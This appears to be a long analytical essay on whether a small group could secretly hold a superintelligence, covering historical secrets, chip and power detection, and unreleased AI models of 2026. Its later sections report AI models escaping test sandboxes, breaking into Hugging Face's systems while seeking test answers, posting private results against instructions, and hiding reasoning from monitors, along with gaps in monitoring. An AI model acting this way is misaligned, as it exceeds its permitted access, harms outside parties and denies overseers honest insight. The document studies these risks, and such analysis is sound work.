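A superintelligence would notice many mistakes before voters did. It could tell its owners that a policy had failed to reduce poverty, and perhaps that they cared too much about safety and too little about liberty. But they could ignore it, and nobody else could insist that they listen. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have comparable minds. Once that assumption fails, citizens may be unable to judge a decision even if they see it. The owners have the same problem,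 because they cannot easily tell whether their system's advice is good.

### Whether good intentions would last

Leaders of AI companies have worried about this too. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a 2017 memo in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever urged their OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk not to adopt a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to". They were objecting to what the structure would allow him to do, whatever he intended.

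Constitutions are based on the same idea. *The Enlightened Absolutists* cites the historian Polybius, who thought the Roman Republic was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could check one another, and not simply because Romans were virtuous. The forty people could divide control and require several of them to approve each order. This would protect the world from one corrupt member, but it would help less if they all gradually came to believe that only they could keep everyone safe, since they would then agree with one another.

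People who secretly controlled a superintelligence could make everyone rich without being very generous. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to about 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could give every person $40,000 a year. Power is harder to share this way, because if they gave up 5% of their control, they would still decide everything.

Even the worst rulers eventually died, which limited how long they could rule. Bostrom and colleagues expect that superintelligence could soon lead to technology that stops people from ageing. Forty well-meaning people with that technology would never have to trust a successor, but if their intentions changed, nobody could wait for them to die.

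### Whether anyone could undo it

Secretly keeping a superintelligence and using it well would be far less serious if the secrecy ended after ten years than if it never ended. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* warns that a large strategic advantage lets its owner make choices that nobody else can contest or reverse. The owner might be able to give up this power at any time, but that would not let anyone else undo the arrangement.

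How much lock-in matters depends partly on how much future people count. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that the resources within humanity's reach in space could support about 10^35 human lives. If all those lives count equally, permanent rule that made each of them 1% worse would do more harm than anything that could happen to the 8 billion people alive now. By the same arithmetic, extinction would be about a hundred times worse, so it would be worth accepting such rule if this reduced the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. Someone who mainly cares about people alive today would give both losses much less weight and care more about who gets the cures and how soon.

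A permanent arrangement also needs a much stronger justification than a temporary one. A guardian who stops a doomsday weapon may need exceptional powers while the weapon remains a threat, but does not need to decide how people live for ever afterwards.

### Whether it depends on what comes next

When the forty people finish the system, they have not yet done anything with it. They might tell their government within a week and hand over control, or they might rule in secret for centuries. On one view, creating a hidden superintelligence is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and only the later choices matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects decisions that are hard to reverse to come in rapid succession, so the forty could make many of the important choices before anyone else had a say.

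Pettit would answer that people are at the holders' mercy on the first day. This is true if the system can already interfere with their lives and its holders know it, since he thinks people cannot dominate others with a power they don't know they have. But a week of unnoticed domination is a small wrong, and anyone who called it a catastrophe would have to think that how long domination lasts hardly matters.

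A broader doubt is whether superintelligence is worth having at all, even in public. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that more of it does not automatically solve human problems. The chapter also doubts that anyone could build a useful superintelligence soon, which is less convincing now that AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures. But it is still right that enthusiasts rarely explain how a more intelligent system would end poverty or climate change. People often know what would help but disagree about who should pay, and a hidden superintelligence could settle such disagreements only by persuading people or overruling them.

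In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues against building superintelligence and for developing other kinds of AI. Sparrow thinks the benefits of superintelligence would have to be spectacular to justify the loss of freedom, though he allows that some circumstances might justify it. On their view, a developer that hid a superintelligence would be adding to the mistake of building it.

The forty people's conduct could thus support any of five verdicts, each of which needs a different premise.

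| Verdict on the benevolent holders | Premise it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe from the start | Domination on this scale is a catastrophe even if nobody suffers | Other institutions that could stop the holders |
| Wrong because it was secret | People are entitled to know about and judge the power that governs them | A public decision, made beforehand, to allow the secret |
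| Justified | Without the holders something worse would happen, and open institutions could not prevent it | An accountable project that could do the same job |
| Neither good nor bad yet | The important choices are still open | Lock-in |
| A mistake even if it had been public | The benefits of superintelligence do not justify its risks or the loss of freedom | A disaster that only a superintelligence could prevent |

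Evidence could show whether open institutions would fail in an emergency, but not how bad domination is. Several of these verdicts also depend on how long the secret lasts, because if everyone will find out within months, the holders have little time to make their rule permanent.

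## How long such a secret could last

The sooner others discover a hidden superintelligence, the less its holders can do with it. Governments have kept large technical projects secret for periods ranging from three years to more than thirty. A company hiding an AI would face some of the same difficulties in keeping the secret, and would also need electricity and computer chips in quantities that outsiders can often detect.

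### Five secrets that came out

| Secret | How long it lasted | Who knew | Who uncovered it first | What the lead bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project | 1942 to 1945 | About 125,000 workers at its peak, few of whom knew they were building a bomb | The Soviet Union, through spies | The bombs dropped on Japan and a four-year monopoly |
| Codebreaking at Bletchley Park in Britain | 1939 to 1974 | About 10,000 staff by 1945, most of whom knew only their own part | The Soviet Union, through a spy on the staff | Advance knowledge of enemy plans, which may have shortened the war by two years or more |
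| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | 1970 to 1997 | A small group at GCHQ and its American counterpart | Nobody, but American academics reinvented it by 1976 | Very little |
| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 1974 or earlier to about 1990 | A small team at IBM and an unknown number at the NSA | Nobody, but two Israeli academics reinvented it by 1990 | A cipher that resisted the attack, and possibly a way into foreign ones |
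| Soviet biological weapons | Early 1970s to 1992 | Tens of thousands of staff, many of whom had only a cover story | Western intelligence, which had suspicions after 1979 and a defector's account in 1989 | No known military or diplomatic gain |

Most of Congress knew nothing about the Manhattan Project until the bomb fell on Hiroshima. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo says officials hid the project from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. They briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944 because the project needed money. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, when Stalin had already known about the project for years.

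The Soviet Union got one clue to the secret atomic bomb project without a spy. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. Leading AI companies already publish little about how they train their models, so further silence would be less noticeable.

The staff of Bletchley Park kept quiet about their work for almost thirty years after the war. They believed in it, the law forbade them to talk about it, and most had seen only a small part of it. The British also hid the source of their intelligence. Before attacking a convoy that the codebreakers had located, they often sent a plane over it so that the enemy would think the plane had found it. Germany never concluded that the British were reading its Enigma cipher, but in 1942 its navy improved its Enigma machines anyway, and Bletchley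 could not read the U-boats' messages for about ten months.

In the two cryptographic cases, the discoverers lost their lead long before their secret came out. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that two people could communicate privately without first sharing a secret key, and his colleagues soon found practical ways to do it. The agency made little use of them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, but GCHQ did not admit until 1997 that it had been first. The second case is differential cryptanalysis, which breaks a cipher by studying how small changes to a message alter the encrypted result. IBM's researchers found the method in 1974 and kept quiet at the NSA's request until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently.

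The Soviet programme shows that a government can keep a secret even after a fatal accident. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Ten years passed before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. If a hidden AI caused an accident, its developer might likewise keep it secret by offering a plausible explanation.

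Governments protected all five secrets. A company also hiding its system from the state would have no spies, prisons or secrecy laws to protect it, though it might need to trust far fewer people. Even the shortest secret lasted about three years, whereas leading AI companies are usually only months apart.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet test of August 1949. Those four years are the nearest thing to a test of whether a country with a decisive lead would use it to dominate the world. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before it caught up. Truman refused to start such a war. In 1946 his government proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviets rejected the terms. When they blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Americans flew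 in food and coal.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was less decisive than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, stored in parts that took a trained team days to assemble. It could have destroyed Soviet cities, but the Soviet army might still have overrun western Europe, and most American soldiers had gone home. Truman also had to consider voters, allies and Congress, and he thought he had time before the Soviets built a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, guessed that they might need twenty years, and in 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought 1953 was the most likely date.

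Some of these restraints would apply to the holders of a hidden superintelligence, who might be unwilling to kill people or might not want to rule. But voters and allies could not restrain them without knowing about the system. A superintelligence could help its holders fight, as an atomic bomb could, but it could also help them persuade, invent and govern. They could run more copies as soon as they had the chips, whereas the Americans took years to make their first few dozen bombs.

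A developer with a secret superintelligence would probably have less time before rivals caught up than Truman did. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14, though this comparison covers only released models. A leader who expects rivals to catch up within a year has a stronger reason to act quickly than Truman had, but also less chance of success. The American nuclear monopoly shows that those with a large lead do not always attempt conquest. It is much weaker evidence about what a small group would do if nobody else knew it had an advantage.

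### Secrets that nobody has found

The historical record includes only secrets that came out, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. If GCHQ had never declassified its work on public-key cryptography, historians would credit the invention to Diffie and Hellman alone and would not count GCHQ's work as a secret. Suppose governments run ten secret projects, of which five come to light after ten years and five never do. A historian would find only the first five and might conclude that no secret lasts longer than ten years.

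The record also omits secrets that failed quickly, because few historians write about a project that leaked in its second week. The famous cases therefore show how a secret can end, but we can't use them to estimate what share of secrets survive for a given time.

### Buildings, electricity and chips

Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers find the data centres through news reports and satellite images, then estimate their size from building permits and company statements. 404 Media reports that permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment also help. The catalogue describes the turbines that the AI company xAI put across the state border in Mississippi for its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis.

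Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A data centre of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In the study they rely on, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They think outsiders could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be hard to conceal.

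This limit matters more as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and notes that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. If that continued for five years, the same computing would need only about 12 megawatts.

Investigators can also trace chips through sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work would identify most of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the American and Chinese governments could together find 98.5% of existing chips, which would still leave about 300,000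 unaccounted for.

Smugglers have already moved chips on this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so outsiders learned of much of the smuggling, but often only after the chips had gone.

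A project that hid its chips would make slower progress because it would have fewer of them. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8. A commenter quotes the group as also estimating that a Chinese effort to divert chips before a treaty could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power.

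Most of these estimates are about governments that secretly break an agreement, but a large AI company could use the data centres it already has. The online essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs powerful internal systems.

Outsiders could learn a little more from electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a test based on power readings can catch most training runs within a day, even when the operator tries to disguise them. The most effective disguise nearly doubled the computing needed. Such a test would be useful if a treaty had banned training. But a company that sells AI models trains new ones all the time, and its power readings would not show how capable they were. Physical evidence is therefore much more likely to expose a government's hidden data centre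 than a secret model inside a well-known company.

### Spending without matching revenue

A superintelligence that the company did not sell would cost a great deal and bring in no money directly. The essay on secret intelligence explosions gives a central guess that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, within a wider range of $70 million to $2 trillion. Private investors have paid for projects of this size before. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, and the Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money. But investors in AI companies usually want to see users and revenue, which a secret product would not have.

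The company could get around this by selling weaker models and using the income to pay for the hidden one. Outsiders might then notice that it owned far more chips than its customers needed. To confirm this, they would have to know how much computing each public model used. If they knew only that customers used between 40% and 80% of the company's chips, the share left for other uses could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Research and training would also explain much of that share.

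Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best systems. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewees named commercial pressure, insider leaks and a culture of boasting among the forces that would spread new capabilities. Stix and colleagues, however, expect commercial pressure to weaken. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, they argue that a company could eventually gain more by using its best system to automate its own research than by selling it, and might keep some systems internal for as long as it used them.

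### People who talk and people who spy

If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in any given year, forty people have about a 67% chance (0.99^40) of keeping it for a year. That chance falls to about 2% over ten years, or over a single year if 400 people know.

Bletchley Park shows how much the result depends on the assumed 1%. At that rate, one of its 10,000 people would probably have exposed the secret within three days. They kept it for decades because very few wanted to tell anyone. Only a few hundred Google employees knew about Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China, but some objected to it, and journalists exposed the project in August 2018, little more than a year after work began. Employees would probably feel less loyalty to a few executives using a superintelligence for their own ends than Bletchley's staff felt to the fight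 against Nazi Germany.

Kokotajlo thinks the leaders of a secret project would tell the White House early, even if they were plotting against everyone else. If a president first heard about the project from a whistleblower, he might shut it down. If its leaders had already persuaded him that secrecy was necessary to keep the technology from China, he would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

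Even with legal protection, a whistleblower has to convince people. The essay on secret intelligence explosions suggests the public might dismiss an employee who said an AI was greatly speeding up research, since people in the industry make such claims all the time. A report that the system had caused real harm would be harder to ignore. Commenters added that internal documents or records of the system at work could make the story more credible.

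Departures are weaker evidence, because researchers also leave for better pay or to start companies. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Five included whistleblower protections, but only two included monitoring where AI researchers work.

Foreign spies may find out before the public does, as they did with the atomic bomb. According to a 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, even the most advanced data centres then under construction were probably vulnerable to attacks that could steal AI models or spy on them. Secrecy can also make theft more attractive. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that because Anthropic had not made its Mythos model available, China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do.

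A spy agency that discovered a secret superintelligence would have little reason to announce it, since doing so could expose its source. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Stalin showed little interest, although his spies had already told him about the bomb. A rival government could likewise know about a hidden superintelligence for years without the developer's own country knowing.

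### How Mythos came to light

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that anyone could have found a draft blog post about the model in an unsecured store of the company's files. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos its most powerful model so far and warned that it posed new cybersecurity risks. After the magazine Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company confirmed that the model existed and that a few customers were already testing it.

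Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to ask for them. This happened without a hack or a betrayal, because the software behind the company's website made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). The files included plans for a private meeting of European chief executives and a document about an employee's parental leave. Anthropic blamed human error. A few days later it accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code from its programming tool Claude Code (Fortune, 2026).

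The leak revealed Mythos only 12 days before Anthropic described it in detail. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February, and the company published the model's test results 42 days later, on 7 April. The press reported the model's existence on day 30.

Mythos was also an easy secret to leak, because Anthropic's employees had written publicity for its planned announcement and outside customers knew about it. People who meant to hide a superintelligence indefinitely would not write publicity or tell customers. But they would still need files, computers and colleagues, and an equally ordinary mistake with any of these could reveal the secret.

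### Whether AI workers would keep secrets better

The 2025 essay on secret intelligence explosions argues that AI could make secrets easier to keep. If AI systems did most of the work, the number of people who knew might fall from 400 to 40, which in the earlier calculation raises the chance of keeping the secret for a year from 2% to 67%. This would weaken sceptics' common objection that building a superintelligence would take a large workforce, in which somebody always talks.

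The essay compares AI workers with scientists on a secret military project in a dictatorship. The state can confine its scientists and watch everything they write, but this is expensive and probably makes them less productive. A company could supervise AI workers just as closely at little cost, and they would have no families, rival job offers or legal rights.

This argument assumes that the AI workers would cooperate. Kokotajlo says developers will have to decide whether an AI should alert the public or the government if the people in charge of it have become corrupt. If a developer trained its systems to do this, each AI worker would be a potential whistleblower. But the systems might be less independent of one another than human employees are, so thousands of copies of one model could all stay silent about something that at least one person in a varied human workforce would have reported.

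The essay acknowledges several possible obstacles to secrecy. Training a superintelligence might require constant interaction with customers, which would be difficult to hide. Kokotajlo concedes this too, though he expects that a developer could keep AGI secret if it arrived within a few years. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, which gives a government less reason to help keep the secret. The project would also need visible data centres and continued funding.

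A commenter on the essay added that competition would make a secret lead less valuable, because cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, and that if only one or two companies were capable of an intelligence explosion, governments would know which ones to watch. The second point is persuasive if governments have already decided to look inside those companies, but otherwise they still won't know what is running there.

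The writer's best reply is that if an intelligence explosion took only a few months, the company would have built most of the data centres before it began and would not have to keep the secret for long. The writer still considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely. One reason for doubt in 2025 was that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had such models, but they had told the public about them.

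### How long companies have waited

In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that a leading AI capability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it. Later accounts of individual models allow a rough check of his guess.

*How useful is the information you get*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the first and longest stage of its training, about seven months before releasing it. OpenAI also kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. Redwood thinks increased competition now leads companies to release models soon after finishing and testing them, so their employees no longer learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders do.

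Mythos fits this account only in part. Anthropic used it internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The public still had no access to the model four months after staff began using it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*.

| Model | Start of the lag | End of the lag | Length |
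|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished pretraining | OpenAI released it | About 7 months |
| o1 | OpenAI had an early version | OpenAI made it public | About 10 months |
| Mythos | Anthropic's staff began using it | The press reported the leak | 30 days |
| Mythos | Anthropic's staff began using it | Anthropic announced it | 42 days |
| Mythos | Anthropic's staff began using it | The public could use it | More than 4 months |

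These figures do not show a clear trend, because they are measured from different events. The lag for GPT-4 is counted from the end of pretraining, while the lag for Mythos is counted from when staff began to use the model, which happens later. Mythos's lag would be longer if it were also counted from the end of pretraining. The figures also leave out any model that a company has never announced.

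Governments can also make the public wait longer for access. The AI Futures Project mentions US restrictions that delayed the public release of Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It worries that such delays widen the gap between companies and the public if the companies keep using the models to develop better ones. The public may know that these models exist but has less chance to find out what they can do.

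A release lag also makes rivals look closer than they are. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. That figure compares only publicly known models, so if the leading company has also been hiding a better model for six months, the open-weight developers are about ten months behind it. They could be closer if they are hiding better models too, but outsiders couldn't tell.

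## What the unreleased models of 2026 show

During 2026 the public learned of several AI models that were stronger than anything on sale. None was a superintelligence. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the two companies' internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. But the unreleased models gave the staff of a few companies exclusive access to the best AI of the day, which makes them the most direct evidence so far of how a private lead begins.

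| Model | When the public learned of it | Who used it | Known uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | March, through a leak | Staff and more than 40 outside organisations | Coding and research inside the company, finding security flaws outside it |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | May | Staff | Mathematics and other internal work |
| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | July, after a security breach | Staff | Research and hacking tests |
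| Anthropic's Model 2 | August | Staff | Coding, long automated tasks and generating training data |
| An OpenAI model stronger than GPT-6 Astra | September | Staff | A proof about the equations of fluid flow |
| A research version of Claude | November | Staff | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but said it would not release the model to the public because of its skill at hacking. On a test that used flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's best public model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

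Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access to Mythos so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It also briefed the US cybersecurity agency and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. A company official would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon, with which it had been feuding for months. A developer could therefore tell one part of its government about a powerful system without telling another.

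Anthropic's staff used the model heavily to write code, generate training data and run agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic described this use in a risk report. The public version omits passages that might help people misuse AI or would reveal commercial secrets, but Anthropic's technical employees could read the full text.

Anthropic may have had reasons besides the danger of hacking to hold the model back. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* notes that Anthropic was short of computing power and that Mythos Preview cost customers five times as much as its predecessor. Keeping the model away from competitors also protected Anthropic's lead, since rivals had copied the main ideas behind OpenAI's o1 within months of its release. But competition can also push a company to release its models. In 2024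 Anthropic reportedly kept its larger Opus models for internal use, then started releasing them again, perhaps to keep up with OpenAI.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous because it feared a flood of fake news. Some researchers dismissed this as a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the model nine months later, when the harm had not appeared. Anthropic had better evidence for its caution, because Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws in real software, including one that people had overlooked for 27 years. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 for limited distribution and Fable 5, a version with safeguards, for general use.

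### Model 2

On 14 August Anthropic revealed a stronger model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Staff were already using Model 2 heavily. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic considered it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

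Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a 186-page risk report that covered events up to 15 July, so the company had the model for at least 30 days before the public heard of it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) praises the company for revealing much that it did not have to, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst. Outsiders could not check that assumption. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an external review of the report but had not.

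Two of Anthropic's measures differed on how far ahead Model 2 was. On a general capability index, it led by 1.5 points, or about a month of normal progress. The other measure, CoBench, tests whether a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have faced and solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

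thezvi suspects that Anthropic did not bother to give Model 2 many general skills because it wanted the model for internal work. If so, a developer could have a model that looked only slightly better than its public ones on ordinary tests but was much better at building the next model. Outsiders who tracked general test scores would then underestimate the lead.

### OpenAI's research models

In May OpenAI publicised the mathematical ability of an unreleased model. On 20 July it disclosed that it had withdrawn the model from internal use because of safety concerns. Among other incidents, the model had ignored an instruction to keep some test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The disclosure came at least ten weeks after that, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. OpenAI improved its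 safeguards and resumed using the model internally.

For about two months, then, the public knew that the model existed and what it was good at, but not that it had disobeyed its developer, which shows that a company can advertise a model while keeping its failures secret.

A company's staff can have a stronger model than its customers even just after a release. Five days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

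By November, according to Mills, both OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep all future leading models internal, and whether to train new ones at all. Some wanted to keep the models internal and sell outsiders only products built on them.

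An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Mills's sources are numerous but anonymous, and she gives no test scores to show what "far more powerful" means. Employees who want to slow AI down have a reason to stress how alarming the models are, and companies can benefit from the same impression. The best support for the sources' account is that both companies had published results that their public models had not produced.

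### Discoveries from models nobody could buy

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On Friday 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had developed with an unreleased version of Claude. He also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and several outside mathematicians ran the check successfully. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge had told Anthropic's chief executive about the proof the previous Sunday.

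ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that Alpöge waited to announce the result until after Anthropic's initial public offering on the Thursday. The offering may have delayed the news, but only by days. Alpöge wrote that he "just could not live" if he waited longer. A human discoverer's wish to share a result is one more obstacle to secrecy.

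In August Anthropic said it was working on the problem with Claude but did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, yet three months later it had a proof. Insiders had better information about the model than anyone else and still misjudged what it could do, so even an honest developer might fail to warn the public in time.

OpenAI's Millennium Prize proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The company reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents. It took up the problem after hearing that other researchers were close to a solution. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said OpenAI had followed the same route he and Alpöge were pursuing with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI denies accusations that it used unpublished work mathematicians had shared with its tools. Its private lead let it finish first, but apparently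 only narrowly.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis brings fame only when other people see it, but a flaw in widely used software is most useful to a spy while nobody else knows about it. Anthropic let other organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix such flaws. A developer that wanted to break into those organisations' computers could have used the same model to do it, and would have had every reason to keep quiet.

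### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model called Internal Model 1, which OpenAI had never intended to release. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part.

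The models attacked another company, without being told to, while looking for the answers to a test they were trying to pass. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they found a way out. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another.

The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used accounts on four other services. The breach did not affect OpenAI's customers' data.

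Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruder, and on 16 July it told the public that an AI agent had attacked it. The security alert that led OpenAI to investigate did not arrive until 19 July. OpenAI connected its models to the attack the next day and announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

OpenAI could have found out sooner, but what one of its teams knew did not reach the people who could have acted on it. The team had noticed in late May that a model was leaving messages for other models and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed. The alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised use of the internet.

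### Whether a model kept inside is contained

The breach confirms METR's warning that a model can harm the public before its developer releases it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer it was as if a new aeroplane had crashed during a test flight and killed people who were not even passengers.

Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic's researchers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a closed test environment and contact one of them, Sam Bowman. It escaped and emailed him, but it also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, the worst of them with early versions of the model. Meta has also reported escapes during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

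After OpenAI's breach, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found a test in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. thezvi asks why anyone should trust Anthropic's monitoring to catch a dangerous model when it missed this. The company uses AI systems to screen much of its internal traffic and flag the most worrying cases, and its researchers read about 50 of these a week. Some kinds of use are not monitored at all.

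OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its models to measure how well they could hack. A developer with a superintelligence could isolate it much more strictly, perhaps on computers with no outside connection. But the system would also be far better at finding weaknesses, and the developer would have to loosen its isolation to use it for research, trade or politics. These incidents show that several well-funded companies wrongly thought they had contained weaker models. Given these differences, though, the incidents can't be used to estimate how likely a superintelligence would be to escape.

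A system that escapes may also expose its owner's secret. The public learned of Internal Model 1 only because it broke into another company. But this is an unreliable way to discover secret models. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but it was OpenAI that linked the attack to its own models. The law might not have forced OpenAI to disclose the breach. Mackenzie Arnold, a commentator quoted in Transformer, thinks it seemingly would not qualify as a reportable incident under the AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

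Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI for its cooperation but said no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's business is sharing models, so it benefits from openness. Still, the breach supports him on a narrower point, because an outside company noticed and stopped what OpenAI had missed.

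### Whether private access has produced a growing lead

A private lead could grow if a company's best model helped to build better ones. In October Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". In late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in improving its successors was driving the recent leap in Google's models, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

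The figures behind the October finding appear in a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. Staff delegated 11.9% of code changes entirely to AI agents in September, up from 7.5% in April, but the rest still needed human work. People also chose the research directions and designed the experiments. The company interviewed only 12 senior staff for the assessment.

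Google DeepMind also tracks its models with an index based on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April and by 0.118 afterwards, about 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance, or a real acceleration that six months of data is too little to confirm. The newest model, Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more investment and computing power.

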